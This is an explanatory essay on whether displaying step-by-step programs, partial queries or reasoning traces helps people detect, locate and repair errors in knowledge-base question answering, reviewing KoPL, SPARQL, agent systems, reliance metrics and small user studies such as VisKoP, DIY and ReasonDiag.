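# Do step-by-step programs and reasoning traces help people find and fix errors in question-answering systems?

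## Queries, programs and reasoning traces: the basic ideas

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language, such as "How many countries border France?", and returns an answer. Many systems show only the answer. Some also show the steps behind it, either as a program (a series of simple operations that a computer ran over a store of facts) or as reasoning that a language model wrote. Designers often recommend showing these steps, arguing that people can use them to catch and correct mistakes. *KQA Pro* (Cao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a step-by-step programming language for factual questions and said that when an answer is wrong, people can "quickly locate the error" by looking at what each step returned.

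That prediction about people is plausible, but the design of a language can't show whether it is true. The questions are whether displayed steps help people notice that an answer is wrong, and whether people can then find and fix the faulty step without starting to doubt correct answers.

### Facts in a knowledge base

A knowledge base stores facts about entities, which are identifiable things such as people, countries and films. Wikidata, a free knowledge base that volunteers edit, has more than 123 million entries. Cao and colleagues illustrate the main kinds of fact with the basketball player LeBron James. A relation links two entities, as in the fact that LeBron James is the father of LeBron James Jr. An attribute gives an entity a plain value, such as LeBron James's height of 206 centimetres. A qualifier attaches to a whole fact and limits or dates it. For example, the year 2003 qualifies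 the fact that the Cleveland Cavaliers drafted LeBron James.

A system that ignores qualifiers can make many errors. Akron has had different populations in different years, so "What is the population of Akron?" has no single answer unless the question names a year. Cao and colleagues excluded such questions from their dataset unless they included the date. Qualifiers are also common. In *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, Falquet and Aljalbout (2026) counted about 1.62 billion statements in Wikidata at the start of 2025, and roughly 20% of them had at least one qualifier.

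### Three ways to get an answer

The oldest of the three methods is to write a query, a single formal expression of which facts the user wants. SPARQL is the usual query language for knowledge bases like Wikidata, and SQL does the same job for databases made of tables. In W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026), a working draft from the body that sets web standards, a basic query is a pattern with blanks, and the result is every way of filling the blanks so that the whole pattern matches the data. In one of the draft's examples, three people have email addresses but only two have a name on file, so a query for names and addresses returns two rows. The third person, whose address begins with "carol", is absent, and the result doesn't show that she was a candidate or which condition removed her.

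A query can also run without an error but answer a different question from the one the user had in mind. The Wikidata tutorial *Statements with Qualifiers* gives a query for the publication date of each of the nine Star Wars films. It returns 32 results because Wikidata stores separate release dates for different countries, with the country as a qualifier. Adding a condition that restricts the place of publication to the USA fixes the query. The extra rows make the problem visible here, but a query that counted the rows instead of listing them would have returned only the number 32.

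Few people can write SPARQL by hand. *SPARQL-LLM* (2025) explains that the writer has to know the syntax, the limits of the particular service and the schema, meaning the names the knowledge base uses for its relations and attributes. So most systems use a semantic parser, a model that turns the user's question into a query or program. The parser is now often a large language model, and it still makes mistakes. *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in a contest with two sets of 50 questions, each set in two languages. It scored between 0.72 and 0.85 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and surplus results. The runner-up scored between 0.49 and 0.64. The winner used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, so those scores probably understate what a parser could do now.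 For SQL, *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) cites a remaining error rate of roughly 15% on Spider, a standard test set, and calls the checking left to the user the "verification burden".

The parser can write a program instead of a single query. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2023) built *VisKoP*, a visual editor for programs in KoPL, the Knowledge-oriented Programming Language of Cao and colleagues, which has about 27 operations. Their running example is the question "How many countries share borders with both Germany and France?" A correct program finds Germany, follows the relation "shares border with" to list its neighbours, does the same for France, keeps the countries that appear in both lists, and counts them. The machine runs each operation on the data and keeps the output, called an intermediate result, so the user can read the list of countries before trusting the count.

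A language model can also skip the formal language and write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which gives the steps in words and then an answer. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used traces for school mathematics problems in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. One problem is to find the area, in square feet, of a bathroom floor that is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, with six-inch tiles. A sound trace would be: "The width is 60 inches, or 5 feet. The length is 120 inches, or 10 feet. The area is 50 square feet."

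Those lines look much like the intermediate results of a program, but in a plain reasoning trace every line is text the model wrote, not the result of an executed step. When a machine executes a program, the parser may have picked the wrong operation and the knowledge base may hold a wrong fact, but the count will match the list shown above it. In a plain trace, a model could write that 60 inches is 6 feet and carry on to an area of 60 square feet, with no calculator to check the conversion. (Some systems let a model pass a sum or a query to a tool, and the tool's output is then an executed result inside a written trace.) It's also uncertain in each case whether the written steps are faithful, meaning that they are the ones that produced the answer.

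People can't reliably tell which kind of step they are looking at from its appearance. One display built by Zhou and colleagues shows the reasoning as lines of code-like text with playback buttons, so it resembles a program in a debugger. But a language model prepared the display in advance, including its deliberate errors, and the buttons step through values that were already there.

### Detecting, locating, repairing, relying

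People can do four things with displayed steps. Error detection is noticing that an answer or its steps contain a mistake. Error location is naming the step where the mistake occurs. Repair is changing the query, program or trace so that it gives the right answer. Reliance is deciding whether to accept an answer, and people make this decision for right answers as well as wrong ones.

Detecting an error and locating it are different skills, as the Germany and France question shows. In the example from Yao and colleagues, the parser combined the two lists with "or" where the question needed "and", and in one place it replaced "shares border with" with an irrelevant relation called "statement is subject of". The system answered 17. Anyone who can picture the map will see immediately that this is wrong, since only Belgium, Luxembourg and Switzerland border both countries on the European mainland.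 They can detect the error without seeing any of the program's steps, but that doesn't tell them where the program went wrong.

Suppose this person opens the program and spots the "or". They have correctly located one of the two faults. If they change "or" to "and", the program still compares the wrong lists because it still uses the irrelevant relation. Someone who finds both faults still has to know, or be able to look up, what the knowledge base calls the right relation. Even after fixing both faults, they may be so wary of the system that they reject its next answer, although it is correct.

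*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, draws a similar line between monitoring, which means knowing that something is wrong, and intervention, which requires the opportunity and means to change it. Many people fail at monitoring. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective without any outward sign. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the silent defects, and some misread evidence of a defect that was in front of them.

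### How experiments keep score

To score whether people can locate an error, researchers have to know where it is, so they commonly use injected errors, which are mistakes they put into otherwise correct steps. Zhou and colleagues used nine types, including calculation errors, missing steps and wrong unit conversions. Location accuracy is the share of faulty items for which a person names the right step, but it can be calculated over all faulty items or only those the person flagged. If someone sees ten faulty traces, flags six of them and names the right step in five, their location accuracy is 50% of all the faulty traces but 83% of the ones they flagged.

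The false-alarm rate is the share of correct items in which a person reports an error. A high detection score can mean very little without it. Each participant in the study by Zhou and colleagues judged ten explanations, nine faulty and one correct, so a person who pressed "incorrect" every time would have judged 90% of them correctly without reading them. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who design tests of how well people work with AI, write in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that scoring only the errors caught "rewards suspicion".

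Their remedy comes from signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for telling a signal from noise. Let H be the share of errors that a person catches and FA the false-alarm rate. Sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(FA),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Take two invented checkers. Ann catches 80% of errors and raises false alarms on 20% of correct items. Ben catches 95% but raises false alarms on half. Ben looks better on catches alone, yet d′ is about 1.68 for Ann and 1.64 for Ben. He is no better at telling right from wrong; he is just readier to call something wrong.

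Measuring reliance takes two numbers for much the same reason: how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses "over-reliance" for accepting wrong advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting right advice. A good display should lower the acceptance rate for wrong answers and raise the rate for right ones, or at least not reduce it.

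The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is a nice demonstration of what a single number can hide. It compared several displays of an AI's advice, which was right on 75% of trials. Between one display and another, acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%. Acceptance of wrong advice rose too, from 56.2% to 64.6%. Since right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, the total share of good decisions went up, from about 62% to about 67%, and someone who saw only that total might conclude that the second display had sharpened people's judgement. In fact people were mostly just saying yes more often. (Saying yes every time would have scored 75%.)

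Studies count acceptance in different ways, so their rates are hard to compare directly. A person who already believed that the answer was three, and then sees the system answer three, has agreed with it but hasn't obviously relied on it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore counts acceptance only where a person's own first decision differed from the AI's recommendation. For experiments that recorded no first decision, it estimates acceptance by comparing people who saw the advice with a control group who didn't.

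Two experimental designs come up repeatedly. In a between-subjects design, each person uses only one display and the researchers compare groups. Zhou and colleagues, for example, randomly assigned each student to one of four formats. In a within-subjects design, each person completes every condition, as in *Looks Fine to Me*. This removes differences between people from the comparison, but practice or fatigue can carry over from one condition to the next.

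The evidence on displayed steps includes controlled experiments, designers' arguments from how a language works, small trials with no comparison group, projects in which human annotators mark errors in traces, and tests on the models with no users involved. A trial without a comparison group can show that people repaired some programs, but not that they would have done worse with a plain query. Annotation projects can show whether careful readers agree on where an error lies, but not whether a hurried user would notice it. A test on a model can establish that the displayed steps produced the answer, whether or not any user reads them.

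## What a step-by-step program shows that a single query does not

The argument for designing a system around step-by-step programs rather than single queries is that a person can inspect the intermediate results. Quite a few mistakes don't show up in those results, which limits how much this helps.

### How a KoPL program works

A KoPL program consists of functions that pass results to one another. Most functions take textual arguments, which the semantic parser has to work out from the question (the name of a country, say), and most also take the outputs of earlier functions. Cao and colleagues write a program of n functions as

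f₁(a₁, b₁) f₂(a₂, b₂) … fₙ(aₙ, bₙ),

where aᵢ stands for the textual arguments of the i-th function and bᵢ for the outputs it receives from functions before it. No function receives more than two such outputs, so a program has the shape of a tree. Its branches usually begin with functions that look something up by name. They join wherever a function combines two results, and the last function gives the answer.

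Six of the 27 functions are enough for the question about Germany and France. `Find` returns every entity with a given name. `Relate` takes an entity, a relation and a direction, and returns the entities linked to it by that relation in that direction. For example, following "father" forward from LeBron James Jr. returns LeBron James. `FilterConcept` keeps the members of a set that are of a given kind, such as countries. `And` returns the entities in both of two sets, `Or` returns those in either set, and `Count` returns the size of a set.

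The other 21 functions do things like compare two heights, pick the largest member of a set, and filter facts by their qualifiers. Cao and colleagues' dataset, KQA Pro, pairs each of its 117,970 questions with a program. The programs are mostly short, averaging 4.79 functions, and only 1.24% of the questions need more than ten.

Each function also has fixed input and output types. Count turns a set of entities into a number, so its output can't go into a function that filters entities, and the editor that Yao and colleagues built flags such a link before the program runs. This check can't catch a program whose types all match but which answers a different question from the one asked.

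### Germany and France, both ways

As a SPARQL query, with readable names in place of Wikidata's identifiers, "How many countries share borders with both Germany and France?" looks like this:

```
SELECT (COUNT(DISTINCT ?country) AS ?number)
WHERE {
  ?country  instance_of         Country .
  ?country  shares_border_with  Germany .
  ?country  shares_border_with  France .
}
```

The blank to fill is ?country, and the query returns 3. A KoPL program gets to the same 3 in eight steps. Counting only borders in Europe, the steps and their outputs are:

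| Step | Function | Takes | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find (Germany) | – | Germany |
| 2 | Relate (shares border with) | step 1 | Austria, Belgium, Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Switzerland |
| 3 | FilterConcept (country) | step 2 | the same 9 |
| 4 | Find (France) | – | France |
| 5 | Relate (shares border with) | step 4 | Andorra, Belgium, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, Monaco, Spain, Switzerland |
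| 6 | FilterConcept (country) | step 5 | the same 8 |
| 7 | And | steps 3 and 6 | Belgium, Luxembourg, Switzerland |
| 8 | Count | step 7 | 3 |

(France also borders Brazil and Suriname, through French Guiana, so a real knowledge base may well return a longer list at step 5. A user who sees Brazil there can at least work out why the total differs from the one they expected.)

If the parser outputs Or at step 7, the program combines the two sets. They have 9 and 8 members and share 3, so the program returns 9 + 8 − 3 = 14. The parser could make the same mistake in SPARQL by joining the two border conditions with the keyword UNION, and the query would also return 14.

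Someone who sees only "14" has to rely on their own knowledge of geography, and 14 is a plausible number of countries. The list behind it is much easier to judge. It includes Denmark and Spain, but also France and Germany, since each is the other's neighbour. A reader can spot this error without a map because a country can't border itself.

A user who knows no geography could use the sizes of the sets to detect the error and see that it starts at step 7. Step 6 returns 8 countries that border France, and the countries that border both can't outnumber them, so any final answer above 8 must be wrong.

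Intermediate results help most in a case like this. The faulty program that Yao and colleagues report, which answered 17, is harder to diagnose because its Germany branch also follows the wrong relation. Its France branch is correct.

A user who changes the Or to And fixes one error but may make the other harder to notice. An And step can't return more countries than the correct France branch supplies, so the answer drops from an implausible 17 to a small number that might look fine. To find the remaining error, the user has to open the Germany branch's output and notice that Poland and Denmark are missing, or read the relation's name and wonder what it means.

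### The claim that people can locate errors quickly

Cao and colleagues support their claim about locating errors with a single case study. They compared the outputs of two parsers, one producing SPARQL and the other KoPL, for a question that includes the phrase "prior to David Lloyd George". Both outputs were wrong. The SPARQL parser failed completely on that phrase, while the KoPL parser took a sensible approach that differed from the reference program. They corrected both outputs by hand and judged the KoPL program easier to understand and modify.

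They may well be right, but unlike a user, they had designed the language, had the reference answer, and knew before they started that something was wrong.

None of the other people who took part in the project looked for faults in a program. Crowd workers saw KoPL flowcharts while they reworded machine-made questions into natural English. Experts answered 200 of the test questions by searching the knowledge base themselves and got 97.5% right. They did worst on counting questions, at 83.3%, though there must have been few of these. This weakly suggests that having a list to check would help people most with counts.

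The paper's main results measure the accuracy of parsers. Cao and colleagues trained BART, a language model from 2019, on 94,376 of their questions. It answered 90.55% of the test questions correctly when it wrote KoPL and 89.68% when it wrote SPARQL. These scores are close, but they don't show how easy people find either language to read. When they trained BART on short programs and tested it on longer ones, its KoPL score fell to 77.86%. The knowledge base was also small, with 16,960 entities, and a generator built the questions from templates before crowd workers reworded them.

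### From parsers to agents

Those scores are now out of date. One current approach trains a small model on pairs of questions and queries. *GRISP* (Walter and Bast, 2026) does this with a model of 7 billion parameters. The model reached an F1 of 79.0 out of 100 on ComplexWebQuestions, a test set over the discontinued knowledge base Freebase, and 39.6 on QALD-10, a Wikidata test set with only 412 training questions.

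Another approach uses an agent, a large language model that explores with a set of tools. The model chooses a tool, reads the result, and repeats this until it's ready to answer. *GRASP* (2025) introduced an agent that needs no training examples for the knowledge base it queries. On the same QALD-10 questions, Walter and Bast scored GRASP at 71.9 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and scored their own small model at 38.9.

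The two approaches can also be combined. In *KnowCoder-A1*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The agent scored 80.5 on GrailQA and 68.3 on ComplexWebQuestions, both of which use Freebase.

*KGVoyager* (Wisam and Li, 2026) tested an agent on four specialist knowledge bases, covering climate models, soil carbon, local government services and computer science publications. The agent averaged 78.2 with GPT-6 Sol and 41.9 with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-6 Sol is one of OpenAI's cheaper models, so higher scores are probably possible.

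These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because researchers define F1 differently and some give the agent the starting entities instead of making it find them. Walter and Bast reran one rival system on 200 questions and got an F1 of 89.1 under that system's definition and 42.2 under their own. Under every version, though, the systems still give many wrong answers for people to find.

Agents appear to strengthen the design argument because they already work in steps. The tools in *GraphWalk* (2026) closely resemble KoPL functions. One fetches entities by a property and another fetches an entity's neighbours, and each translates directly into a database query whose result the user could inspect. Another tool, "think", only gives the model a place to write its reasoning. A log of the agent's work therefore mixes executed results with text the model generated along the way, and neither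 explains why the model chose its steps.

The steps also do a different job from those of a KoPL program. In an example from Wisam and Li, the agent makes ten tool calls to find how many papers Jake Grozdanovski has published at a particular software conference. Eight of them search for the right names, such as the knowledge base's terms for an author, a publication and a conference, the relation that links a paper to its author, and the record for Grozdanovski. Another inspects how the conference connects to other things. The last runs a counting query, which returns 1.

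None of the ten calls lists the paper that was counted. The agent wrote the query step by step but computed the answer in a single step, so a user who wants to check the answer of 1 has only the number. A KoPL program would have shown the paper in the output of the step before Count. The agent's trace also takes longer to read. Wisam and Li's agent made 19.2 tool calls per question on average, about four times the number of functions in a typical KQA Pro program, and some of those calls do not help produce the answer.

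### Errors that leave a mark

The most obvious sign of an error is an empty result. If a step that should return countries returns nothing, the error is in that step or an earlier one. Agents already use this signal. In *AutoSchema* (2026), for example, the agent treats an empty result or an error message as a sign that it may have picked the wrong entity, relation or path, and goes back to look for a better one.

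Empty results often come from type mismatches. *SAGA* (Zhang and Tsuda, 2026) describes agents that choose a relation because its name sounds right, without checking what kind of thing it applies to. An agent might apply a relation meant for biological species to a human being. The query is grammatical, but no fact in the knowledge base matches it.

Zhang and Tsuda sorted 111 wrong answers from an earlier agent, called SPINACH, by cause:

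| Cause | Wrong answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Relation doesn't fit the type of entity | 41 | 36.9% |
| Wrong entity | 37 | 33.3% |
| Right entity and relations, wrong structure | 33 | 29.7% |

The mix of errors depended heavily on the questions. Type mismatches caused 18 of the 28 failures on one test set and 23 of the 83 on the other. These errors tend to produce an empty step, which is useful, but they made up only perhaps a third of the errors in this sample.

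A step that returns nothing can also mislead the user about where the error is. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) gives the example of someone asking who published the book *Writers & Lovers*. The parser picked the correct book, but the result was empty because Wikidata listed no publisher for it. A user of a step-by-step display would see exactly which step returned nothing and might spend a long time trying to fix that step, even though it was correct.

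### Errors that leave none

A non-empty result is only weak evidence that a query is correct. The GRISP system accepts a query only if it runs and returns at least one result. On QALD-10, 46.0% of the queries that passed this check scored an F1 of zero, meaning nothing they returned was correct. On an easier test set, the figure was 10.8%. Stronger agents make fewer mistakes, but the check is no better at catching the ones they do make.

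Walter and Bast give the example of a list of all British monarchs that omits Queen Elizabeth II. The list is wrong, but it isn't empty and every name on it may be correct, so to notice the problem the reader has to think of someone who isn't on it.

In general, a reader checking lists can notice a surplus item, such as France in the list of France's own neighbours, but will see no sign of a missing one. If the knowledge base lacked the fact that Luxembourg borders France, the program in the table above would still be flawless, but step 7 would list only Belgium and Switzerland, both correct, and the answer would be 2.

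Real knowledge bases have gaps like this. Yao and colleagues used a question about how many people have won the Nobel Prize in Physics. They count 186 as the correct answer because their knowledge base returns that number, but more than 200 people had won the prize by then. All 186 people on the list are genuine laureates, so checking the names would not reveal the gap. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their editor depends on the knowledge base being correct and complete.

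A step can also look correct when it picks the wrong entity. One of the same questions asks how many video games Sony published in 2020. An obvious first step is to find the entity called Sony in the knowledge base, and that step appears to succeed. But the games belong to a separate entity, Sony Interactive Entertainment, which the people who tried the editor could hardly ever find. Wisam and Li report a similar failure, in which the agent picked one author's record when the question needed a different author's.

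Relations with similar names cause the same trouble, and the sets involved may be too large to read through. *Towards Researcher Agents for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) describes an agent that was asked how many unique authors have written science fiction novels. DBpedia, a knowledge base drawn from Wikipedia, has two genre relations that cover overlapping but different sets of works. The reference query used one and returned 2,892, while the agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, used the other and returned 1,116. The paper treats both queries as defensible readings of the question.

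Even a very long list of authors' names can be worth opening, because it might expose duplicates. The reference query puts the keyword DISTINCT before the count instead of inside it, which on the usual reading removes duplicate totals but leaves duplicate authors in. A writer with five novels would then count five times, and a reader who saw the same name five times in a row would notice within seconds. Reading all of the longer list would take 48 minutes at one name a second, and would probably give the reader no reason to object to any individual science fiction author on it.

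Most displays don't show very long lists in full. The query tool in *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) returns at most 50 rows, which would be less than 2% of those 2,892. The difficulty is extreme in KoPL, whose FindAll function returns every entity in the knowledge base. The knowledge base behind Yao and colleagues' editor has 6,284,269 entities.

Noticing a bad result doesn't necessarily help the user find a good one. Walter and Bast calculated how GRISP would do with a near-perfect judge that could recognise a good query whenever the system produced one. On QALD-10, GRISP's F1 would rise only from 39.6 to 43.6, because a good query was rarely among the candidates. Unlike this judge, a person with an editor can write a new step, but only if they know what it should be.

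### Cutting a query into parts

A person can also see intermediate results in SPARQL by running parts of a query. Removing the counting function from the query about Germany and France makes it list Belgium, Luxembourg and Switzerland. Removing the condition about France as well makes it list Germany's nine neighbours. Two or three such runs recover all the important information in the KoPL table.

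Current systems routinely run partial queries while building the full one. To answer "Where was the director of Pulp Fiction born?", GRISP first identifies the film, then runs a small query for the relations attached to it and picks "director". Next it runs another for the relations attached to whoever directed the film and picks "place of birth". The complete query returns Knoxville, Quentin Tarantino's birthplace. These partial queries guide the system, but an interface could also run one to show the user Tarantino's name before showing Knoxville.

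*INTERACSPARQL* (Jian, Dong and Özsu, 2025) cites SPARQL tools going back to 2012 that let users adjust a query, often by inspecting intermediate results. The paper's own system splits a query along its grammatical structure, replaces the identifiers with ordinary names, and explains each part in a sentence.

Their running example asks for a television show that starred Rowan Atkinson, had four seasons and started in 1983. GPT-4o's draft query was wrong, and one of the sentences the system produced from it gives the show's number of episodes as 4. Anyone who compares that sentence with the question can see the mistake without an intermediate result or a new programming language.

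Conversely, KoPL doesn't display anything by itself. In the software that Yao and colleagues released for running programs, the example command keeps the intermediate results by setting trace=True. If an interface discarded those results, a KoPL user would see only the answer 3, just as a SPARQL user does. On this view, the advantage comes from displaying the intermediate results rather than from the language.

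I think that is mostly right, but the language does make some difference.

A KoPL program is already divided into functions, with a set place to check the result after each one. A SPARQL query has no such divisions, so somebody has to choose which conditions to run together. The Rowan Atkinson query has six conditions and therefore 63 possible combinations, most of them pointless to run. An interface can choose for the user, but its designer then has to decide how to divide the query, a decision KoPL's designers have already made for its programs.

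Some partial queries also return results that nobody can read. Cao and colleagues' SPARQL version of the knowledge base records that the Cleveland Cavaliers drafted LeBron James in 2003 by adding a nameless node, linking it to the player, the relation and the team, and attaching the year to it. A partial query that stops at that node returns an internal code. In KoPL, the Relate function passes on the fact along with the entity, and the next function can filter the fact by year, so the user sees a player and a date.

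In the KQA Pro paper's comparison, KoPL has readable function names, fixed divisions and visible outputs, while the SPARQL query has none of these. Any one of the three might be what helps. In the Germany and France program, for example, a careful reader could spot the Or by its name without opening a list. To separate the effects, an experimenter would have to plant the same fault in a query and in a program, show each with and without its partial results, and record how often people find the fault and how often they report one in a correct answer.

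## Small studies without a comparison group

Most designers of step-by-step displays have tested them by watching a few people use them. These studies are cheap and can reveal behaviour that nobody predicted. But when everyone uses the same tool, it's hard to tell which part of it helped, or whether any of it did.

### Repairing programs in VisKoP

VisKoP is an editor that Yao and colleagues built for KoPL programs. The user types a question and clicks Parse, and a semantic parser drafts a program, shown as a tree of boxes, one for each function. The user can add a box, link two boxes, or fill in a slot such as the name of a relation. Clicking Run executes the program, and the user can then expand any box to see what it returned. The knowledge base has 1,080 relations and 1,352 attributes, and few people know their exact names, so the editor suggests completions as the user types.

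The faulty program for Germany and France needs two repairs. The user first deletes the Or box, adds an And box from a menu, and links it to the two lists and the count. Then they start typing "shares border with" over the irrelevant relation, and the editor suggests the full name.

Yao and colleagues tested the editor on six volunteers, all engineering graduate students, who first received detailed written and spoken guidance. The students received 20 questions that the parser couldn't answer correctly without help. They got 65.8% right, or 79 out of 120 if each student tried every question. The average time per question was 110.7 seconds and the median was 68.0 seconds, so a minority of slow attempts must have raised the average.

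The size of the improvement, from zero to 65.8%, is misleading because Yao and colleagues picked only questions that the parser got wrong. Six students with a search engine would also have started from zero on those questions.

The test included only incorrect programs, so it couldn't measure how often users would mistake a correct program for a wrong one and spoil it. If a parser answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and users repair 65.8% of the other 20, the total rises to about 93. If the same users also spoil one in ten of the correct programs, the total falls back to about 85, and if they spoil one in six, the gain disappears. The test also doesn't measure whether people would have noticed the errors in ordinary use.

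Several of the questions are easy to answer without any tool, such as how many states the United States has, which mountain is the highest in Asia, and who became president after Barack Obama. Someone who knows that there are 50 states can keep changing the program until it returns 50, without looking at any intermediate results. For other questions, a knowledgeable user would dispute the answer key. The answer given for the number of tennis competitions Roger Federer won is 29, but he won 103 singles titles on the main men's tour. A tennis fan who saw 29 would have had good reason to keep looking for an error.

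Even with a perfect set of questions, the study couldn't have shown that the intermediate results were what helped users, because everyone also had auto-completion, the graphical editor and the parser's first draft. In the Germany and France program, a user can find one fault by reading the word "Or", and auto-completion supplies most of what they need to fix the other. Yao and colleagues don't report how often users expanded a box, or whether they repaired the draft or discarded it and built a new program. Hiding the outputs from half of the users would have begun to separate these effects.

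The hardest question they discuss is the one about the video games Sony published in 2020, where users had to find Sony Interactive Entertainment instead of the entity called Sony. Auto-completion is little help here because it matches strings, and "Sony" is a perfect match for the wrong entity. The intermediate results aren't much more help. A later step might return suspiciously few games, which would help the user detect an error but not find the name of the right entity.

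A user could find it by starting from a game that Sony published that year, such as *The Last of Us Part II*, and following the relation for its publisher. But this would occur only to someone who already suspected that the company was the problem and knew of a suitable game.

The answer key for this question also looks wrong. It gives 566, far more games than Sony publishes in a year, so the figure probably covers all years. If it does, a user who found the right entity and correctly limited the games to 2020 would have lost the point.

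### Working out a small case by hand

VisKoP's users could inspect results from the whole knowledge base, but those results can be far too long to read. *DIY* (2021) introduced Debug-It-Yourself, a tool that avoids this problem by showing a small but relevant part of the data. It's for people who don't know SQL but need to check a parser's SQL query. The tool shows which words in the question correspond to which parts of the query, and it explains the query. According to *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), it splits the query into subqueries that build up to the full one and explains each step.

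With a small sample, users can work out the answer for the sample themselves, in what the paper calls a "back-of-the-envelope calculation", and compare it with the system's. Suppose the question is how many countries border both Germany and France, and the sample from a database table of borders contains Belgium, Denmark, Spain and Switzerland. Users can work out that the answer is 2, Belgium and Switzerland. A query that wrongly used "or" would return 4, because all four countries border Germany or France. Users would detect the error without reading the query, and could then go through the subqueries to find where the extra countries came in.

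This only works if the sample includes cases where the right and wrong queries give different results. On a sample of Belgium, Luxembourg and Switzerland, "and" and "or" both give 3, so the user would wrongly conclude that the query was correct.

Twelve people tried DIY in an exploratory study with no comparison tool. The study reported that DIY helped them assess answers and detect and fix errors. Support for repair was more limited. Users could swap keywords through a drop-down menu, but *Grounding Natural Language Database Queries with Interactive Explanations* (2024) argues that this kind of feedback is too constrained to fix complex errors. A later controlled experiment compared DIY with alternatives.

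Gathani, Lim and Battle (2020), in *Debugging Database Queries*, interviewed 20 database users, from students on database courses to full-time analysts. They mostly debugged their queries by hand, testing each clause or subquery separately. They seldom used the debugging features in commercial software, and many had never heard of the techniques researchers had proposed. Gathani and colleagues concluded that displaying intermediate results would suit the way these users work.

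So people would probably use a step-by-step display if they had one. But someone checking a parser's query first has to work out what each part was supposed to do, which someone debugging their own query already knows.

### What analysts look at first

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 people check work they hadn't done themselves. The participants worked at a large software company and had experience with data analysis, though more than half had only basic programming skills or none. The researchers asked them to imagine that an intern had given an AI assistant a dataset and a question and wasn't sure whether the result was correct.

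Gu and colleagues prepared ten analyses from OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which writes and runs code. Eight contained errors. One panel showed the procedure (the assistant's explanation in words and its code), and another showed the data, including the original table, the intermediate tables and the result. The researchers had added intermediate tables by breaking up long chains of operations, so these participants could see more of the steps than ordinary Code Interpreter users could.

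The participants started with the procedure in 41 of their 52 checks. They often changed approach after noticing a possible problem. On 31 occasions someone had noticed one but hadn't yet confirmed an error, and on 17 of these they turned mainly to the data. Participants used the intermediate tables about as often as the original data and the final result.

The layout probably encouraged people to begin with the procedure, because the explanation appeared in the main panel with the assistant's reply, while the data tables were in a side panel that people had to open. The count might well have been different if the display had opened with the tables. Background also seemed to matter. One software engineer wanted to go straight to the code, and a self-described "data guy" preferred the tables.

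Some of the errors participants noticed were extra items. In an analysis of Bollywood films, one participant saw *Jurassic World* in the results and knew it didn't belong. Missing items are harder to notice, as the list of British monarchs without Queen Elizabeth II showed, but some participants caught those too. When asked for the five top-rated Nivea products, the assistant left out everything under the separate brand name "Nivea Men". One participant noticed the other brand in the data tables, and another suspected the omission and filtered the original table to check.

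They could do this because they had the original data, which contained the products the assistant had overlooked. The output of a faulty step wouldn't have shown those products. A KoPL user can in principle also search the rest of the knowledge base, but it has more than six million entities, so they need some idea of what to search for.

Reading the procedure also led some people to accept wrong answers. One question was how many of the items bought in November had been returned. The intended answer was the number of different products, but the assistant had added up the quantities, so three returned units of one product counted as three instead of one. One participant looked through the original data and used the assistant's explanation and code to work out what the result should look like. The assistant's result matched, so the participant declared it correct.

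This participant had checked whether the output followed from the procedure. When a machine executes the steps, the output almost always follows from them, so this check adds very little. The error was in the choice of procedure, and to catch it the participant needed to form an expectation from the question itself. The hand calculation in DIY gives users such an expectation, provided they do it before reading how the system reached its answer.

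Showing people more intermediate results doesn't necessarily make them more confident. One participant relied on the original data because it wasn't clear how the assistant had produced the intermediate tables, and two others distrusted the tables or summaries for much the same reason. Some suspicion is reasonable when a table's origin is unexplained, so it would be rash to attribute this distrust to inexperience.

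Gu and colleagues set out to describe behaviour, and their counts don't show which approach works best. Participants may have turned to the data because it was the best way to confirm an error, or because they couldn't follow the code. They also had good reason to be watchful, because their practice task contained a deliberate error and the researchers had told them the assistant's work might have problems.

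### Diagnosing a 97-step reasoning trace

A long reasoning trace has no tables to inspect, so a reader has to decide which lines to check. For *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) first surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models about how they do this. One started by asking whether the model's plan was reasonable. Another went to the points where key assumptions or results appeared, and a third looked for errors where the model repeated itself. Several complained that the traces were too long or that they couldn't connect the conclusions to the premises.

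They responded with ReasonDiag, a display that analyses a trace before anyone reads it. It splits the trace into sentences, and a language model identifies which earlier sentences each one depends on. The system then checks factual claims through web searches and logical steps with a solver, a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Steps that fail appear in red, with red lines running to the later steps that depend on them. Clicking a red step shows the evidence against it or the premises it was supposed to follow from.

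Sixteen people from a local university tried it, with backgrounds ranging from finance to ocean engineering. After a guided tour and some free practice, they thought aloud while they diagnosed two faulty traces. One was a 97-step solution to a mathematics problem. The other was an attempt by the model DeepSeek-R1 to answer a baseball question, which required finding the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 and then looking up how many at bats he had that season.

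A mathematics undergraduate began at the end of the mathematics trace, where the display marked the final answer as depending on an earlier error. She followed the red lines back to that error. The model had generated a step to borrow one from the thousands column in a subtraction, but it never reduced the thousands digit. She also noticed other mistakes that the model had later corrected, which were still marked in red.

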